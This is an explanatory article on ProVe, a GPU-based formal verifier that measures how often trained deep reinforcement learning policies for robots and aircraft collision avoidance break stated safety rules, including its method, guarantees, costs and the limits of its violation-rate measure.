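# ProVe and the formal verification of deep reinforcement learning policies by Davide Corsi and colleagues

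## Why check a trained robot policy by proof as well as by testing?

ProVe, short for Property Verifier, is a program that checks by mathematical proof whether a trained neural network obeys a stated rule. Davide Corsi, Enrico Marchesini and Alessandro Farinelli, then at the University of Verona, introduced it in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The networks they checked make decisions for a small wheeled robot that finds its way between walls, an industrial arm, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers often use to test verifiers.

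Corsi was a doctoral student at the time. According to his *Resume*, he worked on the doctorate under Farinelli from October 2019 to May 2023 and spent several months of 2022 at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem with Guy Katz, whose 2017 solver Reluplex had drawn wide attention to the verification of neural networks. Corsi describes the visit as a chance to learn more about verification and combine it with his background in robotics. In early 2024 he moved to Roy Fox's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, as a postdoctoral researcher. He still gave Irvine as his affiliation in June 2026, in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), written with Kyungmin Kim and Fox. In May 2026 his co-author Marchesini was recruiting for a new Verona group on trustworthy reinforcement learning (*PhD and Postdoctoral Openings in Reinforcement Learning at the University of Verona*,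 2026).

### What rewards and test runs miss

In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network to maximize the expected total E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The trained network is the policy, which maps the agent's observations to its actions.

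The policy for the wheeled robot in the Verona experiments, a TurtleBot3, takes twelve numbers as input. Eleven are laser scanner distances, spread over the half-circle in front of the robot, and the twelfth is the direction of the target. The policy outputs one score each for turning left, going straight and turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) describes methods that choose actions this way as "value-based", with each score estimating an action's long-run reward. Other methods train the network to produce probabilities for the actions.

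Developers usually judge a policy by its total reward or by its success rate, the share of test runs in which it completes the task. A dangerous policy can do well on both, sometimes because these measures leave out the harm. At Irvine, Corsi and colleagues ran a physical indoor robot with and without a filter that replaces unsafe actions, and it reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the filter and in none with it. The trial covered only 18 runs. Developers can easily fix this kind of omission by counting collisions as well.

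Counting collisions does not help with situations that never came up in the test. A robot's inputs vary continuously, so no list of test cases can cover them. Even if each of the TurtleBot's twelve inputs could take only ten values, there would be a trillion combinations. Long trials are also a poor way to establish very low failure rates, because showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one run in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. The Irvine paper refers to this sort of demand, the "five nines" of 99.999% reliability, when it argues that "empirical safety is not a certificate", and it adds that failures may still turn up outside the test conditions.

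Some inputs that cause failures look harmless. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice can greatly change a network's output, and in 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in DRL policies. Researchers call these inputs adversarial, but the thesis points out that ordinary sensor noise can produce them too. Training methods that discourage unsafe behaviour do not remove these inputs. Corsi and colleagues write in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such methods make a policy safer "only in expectation", meaning on average over the situations the agent meets.

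Other failures occur in states the agent rarely reaches. In the UAI paper, Corsi and colleagues illustrated this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They plotted the states an agent visited over 10,000 episodes beside the states where ProVe found rule violations. The violations were among the states the agent seldom visited, so someone watching those episodes would probably have missed them.

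A state the robot almost never enters can do little harm as long as the robot works under the conditions of the test. But a new building or a worn sensor changes which states are rare, and the old test results are then a poor guide.

### Turning a rule into a question about every input

To verify a network is to settle a question about a whole set of inputs at once. Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The question is whether

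x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

for every x in X. A yes requires a proof that covers all of X. For a no, a single counterexample is enough: one x in X whose output falls outside Y. In most work X is a box, which means that each input has a lower and an upper limit.

The usual form of rule also puts limits on one output:

If x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yⱼ ∈ [c, d].

This is a natural way to state that a motor must never exceed a certain speed. It fits a choice between actions less well, because the choice depends on which score is highest and not on how large any score is. Corsi and colleagues therefore kept the conditions on the inputs and changed the conclusion to a comparison of two outputs:

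If x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yⱼ > yᵢ.

Knowing the exact range of each output may not be enough to tell which output is larger. Suppose (this example is not from the paper) that one input x runs from 0 to 1, the score for "right" is 4x, and the score for "left" is 4x + 1. Left always scores exactly 1 higher. But the score for right ranges over [0, 4] and the score for left over [1, 5], and because these ranges overlap, they don't determine which action the robot will choose. ProVe deals with the overlap by cutting the input box into smaller boxes and comparing the scores in each.

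Older verifiers can also check properties in the new form if a user adds a layer to the network that subtracts one score from the other. The verifier then checks that the difference stays positive. Corsi and colleagues grant that the interval form can be adapted to simple decision rules, but they object that someone has to alter the network by hand and that the alteration adds to the work of verification.

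They call rules about how an agent should generally act behavioural properties, and they work through one for a simplified drone. The drone has four inputs, the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, on a scale where 1 stands for a metre or more. Here x₀ is the distance on the right and x₁ the distance on the left. It has two outputs, y₀ for turning right and y₁ for turning left. Suppose that measurements show 0.07 m to be the smallest distance at which the drone, flying at top speed, can still avoid an obstacle by turning the other way. The rule "if there is an obstacle close on the right and the other directions are clear, turn left" then becomes

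If x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07] and x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1], then y₀ < y₁.

A rule's property domain is the set of inputs to which it applies. This rule's domain covers about 5.6% of the drone's input space (0.07 × 0.93³). Because "clear" means only "further away than 7 cm", the domain includes a drone with one wall 6.9 cm to its right and another 7.1 cm to its left, and the rule requires a left turn there too. If the policy scores right even slightly above left in that gap, it breaks the rule, even if it turns away correctly from every wall in open space.

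Rules of this kind have to cover many situations, so trained policies seldom obey them everywhere. Narrower rules would leave out the difficult situations, but Corsi and colleagues point out that writing good ones requires already knowing the environment in depth, and that forcing an agent to satisfy very strict rules may leave it with a worse policy.

A plain verdict of "holds" or "violated" is much less useful when the rule is broad. If one policy breaks the rule on a thousandth of the property domain and another breaks it on half, both get the verdict "violated". For example, Corsi reports in the thesis a check of 780 navigation policies, 260 from each of three training algorithms, against three rules about collisions in a single step. A policy breaks one of these rules if it drives the robot forward when there is an obstacle ahead, or slightly to one side, and room to turn. Of the 780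 policies, 752 broke at least one of the three rules. Adding three rules against turning on the spot forever raised the number that failed to 778.

Those verdicts still identified the two policies that passed all six checks, but they don't help rank the other 778, some of which may fail in only a small part of the domain. ProVe therefore measures the share of the domain where a policy breaks the rule, called the violation rate.

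The labels for the two verdicts can confuse readers of the original papers. In the UAI paper, SAT means that a property holds. With solvers, SAT commonly means that the property is violated, because the solver searches for an input that satisfies the property's negation. The thesis uses SAT in both senses.

### Guidance in training, a licence before deployment

Corsi considers it "practically impossible" to train a policy with DRL that never breaks a rule. Training improves the network in small numerical steps and normally ends at an approximation of the best policy. This approximation is not guaranteed to follow a rule at every input.

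The obvious way to teach a rule is to subtract something from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. With r(x) for the task reward, the total becomes

R(x) = r(x) + Σ αₙjₙ(x),

where jₙ(x) is the penalty attached to the n-th rule and αₙ is its weight. The weights are hard to set. Corsi cites work by Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) in which agents ignored small penalties, while large ones drowned out the task and led to poor policies. He also cites Roy and colleagues (2021), who found that even leading algorithms struggled once the reward had to carry more than three such requirements. Blocking forbidden actions during training does guarantee obedience, but it restricts what the agent can try, and he points to evidence that the resulting policies are worse or so cautious that the agent stops acting at all.

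His own proposal divides the requirements into soft and hard ones. In a motor race, a driver should usually follow the ideal line but may leave it to overtake or to cope with rain, so keeping to the line is a soft requirement. Not driving into an obstacle is a hard one. For each soft requirement, the training program records a 1 at every step where the agent breaks it and a 0 otherwise. The average over an episode estimates how often the agent breaks the requirement, and training is meant to maximise the reward while keeping that average below a chosen threshold.

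In the thesis this worked well on the TurtleBot. Policies trained in the ordinary way turned back and forth on the spot about 13 times per episode. When Corsi added a rule against it, this behavior almost disappeared, and the success rate rose from around 87% to around 95%. That is good enough for a soft requirement, but a hard requirement allows no violations, so it is dealt with after training. The developer trains many policies, keeps those that perform well and show no violations in tests, and then looks for one that provably satisfies the rules. Corsi thinks at least one probably will, and the results narrowly support him, since two of the 780 policies survived.

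He compares this last step to the licence that a person needs before driving a car. The comparison is apt in timing, since lessons alone don't prove that a learner is fit to drive. It is looser in coverage, because a driving examiner samples a little of everything, while a verifier checks every input in the property domain but only against the rule that someone thought to write down.

Corsi (2025) again presented constrained training and formal guarantees as complementary in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a talk at UC Irvine in May. By then the guarantees included shielding, in which a filter steps in while the robot is running. Corsi also discussed world models, which let an agent predict how its surroundings will change, and large foundation models, and presented their spread in robotics as a source of new safety problems.

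Foundation models are hard to verify, in large part because verifiers can handle only small networks with few inputs. In a 2026 paper, Corsi and colleagues work around this limit by splitting the robot's policy in two. A foundation model interprets the camera images and instructions, then passes a message to a much smaller network, which also reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. Only the smaller network has to be verified, but the proof must hold for any message the foundation model could send it.

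## How does ProVe work, and what does it guarantee?

ProVe uses the limits that a rule sets on a policy's inputs to calculate limits on the policy's scores. It splits the input region only when the score limits don't determine which score is higher.

### From input limits to score limits

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval propagation runs the same calculation on ranges. If a number between l and u enters a node with weight θ, its contribution lies between l′ and u′, where

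l′ = max(θ, 0)·l + min(θ, 0)·u

u′ = max(θ, 0)·u + min(θ, 0)·l.

A negative weight swaps an input's lower and upper limits, because the largest input then makes the smallest contribution. In an example from Corsi's thesis, x₀ lies in [0, 2], x₁ lies in [1, 5], and a node computes 2x₀ − x₁. The lowest possible value is 0 − 5 = −5 and the highest is 4 − 1 = 3. ReLU then turns [−5, 3] into [0, 3]. The same step works for any activation function that never decreases, because applying the function to the two ends of the range gives the new limits. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the scores.

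The true scores always lie inside the resulting limits, but the limits are often much too wide because interval propagation treats each node's inputs as if they could vary independently. For example, if two nodes both pass on the same x from [0, 1] and a third node subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. Interval propagation uses only the two ranges, so it returns [−1, 1].

In a real network this error builds up over the layers. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, a forerunner of the ProVe paper, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) compared the limits computed for one output with its actual range, which they estimated from ten million sample inputs to be 0.0091 wide. Neurify, an established verifier with a more refined method of propagation, gave a range 11 wide, over a thousand times too large. Szász and Bánhelyi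 (2024) also write, in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, that overestimation severely limits the usefulness of interval arithmetic for verifying these networks.

In 2020 the Verona group avoided the problem by running the network on a few sample inputs and taking the lowest and highest outputs. With 20 samples this gave a width of 0.0063, which is much closer to the true width but too narrow. Limits that leave out some of the real outputs can't support a proof, so ProVe returns to guaranteed limits and reduces the overestimation by splitting the input range.

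In the subtraction example, cutting [0, 1] in half shrinks the limits from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] in each half, and every further halving shrinks them again. The same happens in any network that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its outputs can change only at a limited rate. For a small network in the UAI paper, Corsi and colleagues get the limits [6, 56] from the box [0, 2] × [1, 5]. Cutting the first input's range at 1 and combining the results for the two halves gives [8, 54].

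Together, the pieces must cover the whole box. A similar example in the thesis narrows the limits from [3, 43] to [5, 34], but its two boxes, [0, 1] × [1, 3] and [1, 2] × [3, 5], contain only half of the original inputs, so the example doesn't show that the narrower limits hold for the other half.

Some verifiers reduce the overestimation by carrying formulas through the network as far as possible, so that x − x comes out as 0. In the thesis, this narrows [3, 43] to [6, 40] without any splitting. Corsi and colleagues chose the cruder method for ProVe because a graphics processor (GPU) can apply it to many boxes at once, while the refined methods are hard to run in parallel. The cruder method also works with smooth activation functions, which many of the refined methods don't support.

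### Splitting until the scores separate

Splitting can still be necessary even when the ranges are exact, because they can overlap when one score is always higher, as in the earlier example of left and right turns. The number of boxes needed depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a rule requires y₀ < y₁, with y₀ = x and y₁ = x + 0.2 for x in [0, 1]. In a box that runs from a to a + w, y₀ is at most a + w and y₁ is at least a + 0.2, so the ranges separate once w is below 0.2. Four equal boxes would each be 0.25 wide, which is too wide, but eight boxes, each 0.125 wide, are enough to prove the rule for every x in [0, 1].

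ProVe doesn't know in advance how many boxes it will need. It starts from the network, the rule, the property domain and a discretisation value ε, the smallest input step it distinguishes. It makes a first cut and computes score limits for both halves. For the rule y₀ < y₁, it then sorts each box as follows:

- proved, if the upper limit of y₀ is below the lower limit of y₁;
- violated, if the lower limit of y₀ is at or above the upper limit of y₁;
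- undecided, if the two ranges overlap in any other way.

ProVe sets the proved and violated boxes aside, splits the undecided ones, and repeats the procedure until no undecided boxes are left. Most of the work is computing the limits. Each box can be processed independently, so the GPU can handle many at once, in batches if they don't all fit into its memory.

The policy obeys a rule such as "never turn left" wherever at least one other action scores higher than "left". If "straight" scores higher than "left" throughout a box, ProVe can accept the box at once. If "straight" scores higher than "left" in one part of the box and "right" does in the rest, the policy still obeys the rule throughout the box, but ProVe may have to separate the two parts before it can show this.

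### The violation rate and the safe rate

When the splitting stops, ProVe adds up the volumes of the boxes:

violation rate = volume of the violated boxes / volume of the property domain

safe rate = volume of the proved boxes / volume of the property domain.

As an illustration, keep the rule y₀ < y₁ and y₀ = x on [0, 1], but let y₁ always equal 0.3. The policy breaks the rule wherever x is 0.3 or more, so the true violation rate is 70%. Five rounds of halving give the following results:

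| Round | Box to split | Newly settled half | Safe | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] violated | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] proved | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.375, 0.5] violated | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | [0.25, 0.375] | [0.3125, 0.375] violated | 25% | 68.75% | 6.25% |
| 5 | [0.25, 0.3125] | [0.25, 0.28125] proved | 28.125% | 68.75% | 3.125% |

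The true rate is now between 68.75% and 71.875%, depending on what happens in the undecided box. Ten more rounds would shrink that box to about 0.003% of the domain.

Corsi and colleagues call the safe rate the complement of the violation rate, but the two add up to 100% only when no box remains undecided. The UAI paper's definition counts only boxes where every input breaks the rule, so the violation rate can be too low but not too high. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which would fit counting undecided boxes as violations. Either way, a user who knows both rates can work out the range that contains the true violation rate.

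For a task with several rules, the 2020 paper averages their violation rates, so a policy that always breaks one of three rules and never breaks the others gets the same 33% average as a policy that breaks each rule on a third of that rule's domain. These rates also weight every input equally, however rarely the robot encounters it.

### Splitting thousands of boxes at once

ProVe stores the boxes in a matrix with one row per box and two columns per input, for the lower and upper limits. To split every box along the same input, it multiplies this matrix by two slightly altered identity matrices placed side by side. Multiplying by an identity matrix leaves numbers unchanged, but here the left one replaces the chosen input's upper limit with roughly the midpoint, and the right one replaces the lower limit with it. Each row of the product therefore holds both halves of a box, and the program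 then gives each half its own row. One multiplication turns m boxes into 2m, and GPUs are built for this kind of operation.

The program also has to choose which input to split. Corsi compares three strategies in the thesis. The random strategy picks any input whose range still has some width, and biggest-first picks the input with the widest range. Best-first picks the input with the most influence on the output, which it estimates from the size of the weights in the first layer.

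Corsi and colleagues tested the splitting strategies on a simplified CartPole with two inputs and the rule that the cart must move right when the pole is falling to the right. Biggest-first settled a large number of boxes in round 13, and the other strategies needed about six more rounds to settle as many. After 21 rounds, biggest-first had saved over 90% of the memory required in the worst case, where no box is settled before the finest level. This figure doesn't measure its advantage over random splitting.

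The 2020 paper found no significant advantage to biggest-first, but later results favour it more clearly. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) compared biggest-first, which splits the widest input, with splitting a random input. They used ε-ProVe, a successor to ProVe that estimates the score limits by sampling. On an ACAS Xu network, biggest-first took 29 seconds and random splitting took 4 minutes 20 seconds. On a navigation network with 22 inputs, biggest-first took 81 seconds, while random splitting had not finished after five minutes.

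### How far the proof reaches

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Interval propagation is sound because its limits contain every score the network can produce for inputs in the box. Proving that the rule holds on the whole domain also requires the proved boxes to cover all of it, and in ProVe this coverage depends on ε.

Without a smallest step, the program could keep halving boxes forever. In the table above, one box always contains x = 0.3 and stays undecided however small it gets. Corsi's proof that ProVe stops relies on rounding. If the midpoint of a range falls between two multiples of ε, the program rounds it down for the end of the left half and up for the start of the right half. At ε = 0.1, the range [0, 0.3] has its midpoint at 0.15, so it becomes [0, 0.1] and [0.2, 0.3].

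The proof establishes that the boxes cover every input value at precision ε, so no multiple of 0.1 is lost. But the values between 0.1 and 0.2 are in neither half, so a policy could break the rule at 0.15 and still pass.

The matrix printed in both the UAI paper and the thesis does something different. Read literally, it splits a range [l, u] into

[l, 0.5l + (0.5 − ε)u] and [0.5l + (0.5 + ε)u, u].

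For ε = 0.01, the printed matrix splits [0, 1] into [0, 0.49] and [0.51, 1]. This omits 0.50, a multiple of ε, so the matrix doesn't satisfy the proof, probably because of a slip in the notation. In a small example in the paper on ε-ProVe, the halves of [0, 1] end at 0.49 and begin at 0.5, as the proof would allow.

The gaps don't matter if the network never receives a value inside one. For the TurtleBot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the manufacturer's stated precision for the laser scanner. This works if the scanner reports distances only in steps of that size and the steps line up with the multiples of ε. But a stated precision may instead describe the typical measurement error, and a scanner accurate to a centimetre can still report distances in millimetres. The robot's twelfth input, the direction of the target, doesn't come from the scanner, so the scanner's precision doesn't apply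 to it.

For the industrial arm, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the angle a joint turns in one step, about 2 degrees. If the joints start at angles on the grid, they stop only at angles on the grid. The target's three coordinates are also inputs, but they are not restricted to grid values.

A small change would remove the gaps. The two halves could share the exact midpoint, and when a box becomes narrower than ε, the program could stop splitting it and leave it undecided. ε-ProVe likewise doesn't count a box as safe if it is still undecided at precision ε.

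A coarser grid may not save much time either. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, varied the precision in CountingProVe, a method that estimates a range for the violation rate with 99% confidence. On an ACAS Xu rule, one decimal place gave a range about 65 percentage points wide in 213 minutes, three gave a range of 2.8 points in 242 minutes, and five gave a range of 2.2 points in 315 minutes.

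Corsi writes in the thesis that ProVe is sound but, in its basic form, not complete. One way to make it complete is to choose an ε coarse enough for the program to work through the whole tree of boxes. At the finest level, a box contains a single value for each input, so the upper and lower limits coincide and the comparison of scores is exact. The answer is then complete for the grid. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls ProVe "sound and ε-complete", presumably in this sense.

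The other condition is that the network uses only ReLU and the program also analyzes each ReLU separately. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which of these each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear function that standard methods can check exactly, including the gaps. But the number of combinations can double with each ReLU, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

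All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store most decimals, even 0.1, only approximately. Tsao and Talbot (2026) warn in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the resulting rounding errors can make verification unreliable. A strict implementation rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. The formulas for l′ and u′ don't include this rounding, so a proof could be wrong where two scores are almost equal.

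### The worst case and why runs finish anyway

If no box is settled early, ProVe has to descend to single grid values. An input between 0 and 1 has 1/ε + 1 of them, so a network with n inputs has

(1/ε + 1)ⁿ

combinations. Two inputs at ε = 0.01 give 101² = 10,201. In a toy example with this grid, Marzari and colleagues count 8,951 combinations that break the rule, a violation rate of 87.7%. Twelve inputs, as on the TurtleBot, give about 10²⁴. A computer that checked a billion boxes per second would need over 30 million years.

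The computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n, but for a fixed n it is only polynomial in 1/ε, although both the UAI paper and the thesis describe it as exponential in ε too. Halving ε multiplies the worst case by about 2ⁿ, which is a factor of 4,096 for twelve inputs, and adding inputs increases the exponent.

The thesis gives a much longer running time than this because of an algebra mistake. The number of boxes doubles each round, so the total work after I rounds is proportional to the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ᴵ, or 2ᴵ⁺¹ − 2. Corsi's formula instead contains the product of those terms, 2 raised to the power I(I + 1)/2. After ten rounds the sum is 2,046 and the product is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The printed formula is still a valid upper bound, but the running time grows far more slowly than it implies.

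For any exact method, it is hard to avoid a running time that grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists don't expect such problems to have a fast algorithm.

Real runs can take far less computation than the worst case because ProVe settles large boxes early. With twelve inputs at ε = 0.01, reducing the whole domain to a single grid value takes about 80 halvings. If ProVe settles a box after 20 halvings, it avoids examining about 2⁶⁰ grid values, or roughly 10¹⁸. Corsi and colleagues report that the TurtleBot checks finished in an acceptable time on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. If each limit of a box takes up four bytes, that memory can hold about 170 million boxes at once, so ProVe must have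 settled nearly all of the domain in boxes much larger than a single grid value.

This works best when one score is clearly higher than the other over most of the domain. The boxes that stay undecided longest lie along the boundary where the two scores are equal. With twelve inputs, this boundary has eleven dimensions, and if it crossed the whole domain, about 10²² boxes would still touch it at ε = 0.01. A program then has to stop early and leave some boxes undecided. Marzari and colleagues allowed at most 18 successive splits in their experiments with ε-ProVe, too few to halve each of the navigation network's 22 inputs even once.

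## Does a lower violation rate mean a safer policy?

The violation rate measures how much of a rule's domain a policy gets wrong, but a developer usually wants to know how likely the policy is to cause an accident. Corsi and colleagues offer the rate as a guide to that likelihood, and their most direct evidence comes from aircraft.

### Six aircraft policies with equal rewards

The experiment uses a version of the collision-avoidance task that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer published in 2019. The network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two headings and two speeds. It scores five actions, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning that the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

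Corsi and colleagues wrote two rules for this task. A policy must never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. They picked six policies from a large pool with similar rewards. All six reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. To estimate each policy's collision probability, they compared its choices with the correct actions in Julian and Kochenderfer's collection of safety-critical situations. They also scored a seventh network for reference, one that satisfies all 15 properties normally used to test verifiers on this task.

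| Policy | Violation rate on the two rules | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| acas_40 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| acas_30 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| acas_20 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| acas_10 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| acas_05 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| acas_og (satisfies the 15 standard properties) | not given | 0.56% |

Across the six policies, the correlation between violation rate and collision score is about 0.98. A straight line fitted to the points passes almost exactly through the origin and rises by about 2.7 points of collision score for every 10 points of violation rate. No one could have distinguished these policies by their reward, yet their collision scores differ by a factor of twenty.

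The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Corsi and colleagues chose policies with evenly spaced violation rates, which makes a trend easy to see. A developer is more likely to be choosing between policies with violation rates of 5% and 7%. The table gives little help with that choice because it has only one policy at each level and can't show how much collision scores vary among policies with the same violation rate.

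"Collision" is also a loose name for the score, because a policy loses points for disagreeing with a list of correct actions, and no flights were run, even in simulation. A policy that turns towards a close intruder breaks one of the two rules and will probably disagree with the list as well, so the two columns partly count the same mistakes.

In the last two rows, two rules that anyone could write down led to a policy that scores nearly as well as a network satisfying 15 specialist properties. Corsi and colleagues take this as support for simple behavioural rules, and also note that the 15 properties didn't bring the score to zero. It would have helped to know the seventh network's violation rate, because that network would have been a test point nobody had picked for its rate.

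### Two robots over the course of training

The other two experiments follow policies while they learn. The TurtleBot drives at a constant forward speed in a simulator built on the Unity game engine, and each action sets its rotation to 90 degrees per second one way, 90 the other way, or none. It has three rules:

- if the target is in front and there is no obstacle, go straight;
- if there is an obstacle close on the left, never turn left;
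- if there is an obstacle close on the right, never turn right.

The industrial arm is a Panda, a commercial model. Its policy has nine inputs, six for joint angles and three for the target's position, and twelve outputs, because each of the six joints can turn either way. The rules keep the arm inside its workspace. When a joint is at one of its limits, the policy must not turn it further in that direction, regardless of the target's position or the other joints' angles. Each joint has two limits, so there are twelve rules, one for each output.

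Corsi and colleagues trained policies for both robots several times from different random starting points and plotted the safe rate beside the success rate. The safe rate starts surprisingly high, then rises with the success rate and peaks while the agent is learning to handle unfamiliar situations. After that it becomes unstable, and policies with the same success rate differ widely in safety. Late in training the safe rate falls, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to the agent taking shorter, riskier paths that earn more reward.

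Corsi and colleagues attribute the high initial safe rate to inactivity, because an untrained agent tends to stay still or circle around one point. The way the rules are counted probably matters too. The safe rate depends on what the network would choose across the whole domain, not on where the agent goes. An arm policy that always turned the same joint the same way would break one rule completely and obey the other eleven, for an average safe rate of about 92%, but it would almost never reach a target.

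Corsi and colleagues had already seen the safe rate fall late in training in 2020, when they estimated it by sampling in five training runs per task. Around epoch 25,000, the navigation policy began to pass closer to obstacles and its safe rate dropped, although it still seemed to be solving the task. The arm behaved similarly, but in CartPole the safe rate roughly tracked the reward.

These curves give a practical reason not to deploy the final policy from training by default. But they compare the safe rate with success rather than collisions, so they don't show whether policies from late in training crash more often.

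### Choosing policies by their violation rate

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, came closer to answering that. They trained a larger wheeled robot, the Robotnik Kairos, in three ways, for six million steps each. One method used a difficult map from the start. The other two, "transfer" and "fine-tuning", began with an easy map and moved on to harder ones. Transfer froze a layer of the network after each of the first two maps to preserve what the robot had learned, while fine-tuning left every layer free to change.

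They then counted collisions in the training map and five new ones, and used ProVe to measure violation rates on five rules about nearby obstacles:

| Training method | Mean violation rate | Average collision rate compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 6.86% | 10.1 points lower |
| Fine-tuning | 9.42% | 0.8 points higher |
| Direct training on the hard map | 10.44% | (baseline) |

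The method with the lowest mean violation rate was also the safest. Ranking the other two by violation rate puts them in the wrong order, but they are so close on both measures that the difference may be noise. Rates on individual rules match the safety ranking less well than the mean does. For example, the transfer policies had the highest rate of the three, 9.6%, on the rule for an obstacle to the right and another in front. So the violation rate reflected a large difference in safety between training methods, at least when averaged over several rules. This is better evidence than the aircraft table because these robots actually hit things, although only in simulation.

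A developer can act on such a measurement in several ways. In the thesis, Corsi considers adding the failures that a verifier finds to the training data. This works only with algorithms that can learn from experience collected by other policies, and it isn't guaranteed to improve the policy. A developer could also stop training as soon as a policy passes. Corsi found it more useful to select among finished policies, because pausing training for each check takes a lot of time.

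Marzari's Verona doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (February 2026), uses verification both to select finished policies and to guide learning. Its applications are robot navigation and medical procedures.

### A volume is not a frequency

Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure, because the violations in their CartPole plot lay in states the agent rarely visited. If this bound always held, a policy with a violation rate of 5% would have a failure probability of at most 5%.

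The plot shows that the claim is true of one policy in one task, but it isn't true in general. The same group was more careful in 2020. They wrote that the rates "do not measure the true probability of a property violation", because some states are more likely than others, and that a rate may be an upper or a lower bound.

A policy can have a low violation rate and still break a rule often. Suppose a robot must never turn left when a wall on its left is within 50 cm, and its policy breaks this rule only when the wall is between 30 and 30.5 cm away. The violating region is 1% of the domain, so the violation rate is 1%. But if the robot has learned to follow walls at that distance, and stays in that band for 80% of the time it is near a wall, it breaks the rule for 80% of that time.

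In general, let v be the violation rate and let ρ(x) be how much likelier the input x is in operation than it would be if all inputs in the domain were equally likely. The probability p that the policy is breaking the rule, given that the rule applies, then satisfies

p ≤ ρ_max · v,

where ρ_max is the largest value of ρ in the violating region. The violation rate is a guaranteed upper bound only if ρ_max is at most 1.

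ρ_max can be huge when a policy has many inputs. Suppose a policy has twelve inputs, and each stays within one half of its range in ordinary use. Every combination of input values the robot meets then lies in 1/4,096 of the domain, or about 0.024%. The policy could break the rule on all of these combinations and still have a violation rate of about 0.024%.

Such a policy would be unusual, because training corrects mistakes mostly in the states that the agent visits. The CartPole pattern is therefore more likely, but it is not guaranteed, because an agent that is learning to cut corners moves towards the states where mistakes are dangerous. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy helps determine which states the agent visits. Two policies with the same violating region can therefore have different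 failure rates.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a volume can mislead. They studied policies with a memory, which store a summary of past observations in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Many combinations of these numbers can never arise in practice. For agents navigating small grids, Marzari and Marchesini compared the share of all hidden states that lead to a collision with the share among those the agent could really reach:

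| Grid | All hidden states | Reachable hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

The raw volume is too high in all three cases, as Corsi and colleagues expected, but it is 17 times too high on the 4 × 4 grid and only 1.6 times too high on the 8 × 8 grid. It therefore makes the 4 × 4 policies look slightly worse than the 8 × 8 policies, when they are about nine times better. These policies are for different tasks, but the same distortion could reverse the ranking of two policies for the same task.

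Even the corrected figures don't measure how often a policy fails, because they give each reachable hidden state the same weight, however rarely it occurs. The same correction would be useful for ProVe, because a box of laser readings can include combinations that no real room would produce, and mistakes on those count as much as any others.

### What the rules leave out

A policy can also have a violation rate of zero and be useless. A TurtleBot that always goes straight will crash into any wall in its path, but it obeys all three of its rules because none of them covers an obstacle straight ahead. An aircraft policy that always outputs "clear of conflict" has no violations because it never turns towards an intruder, but it never turns to avoid one either. Requiring a high reward rules out policies this bad. The violation rate is useful for comparing policies that already do the task, which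 is how Corsi and colleagues use it.

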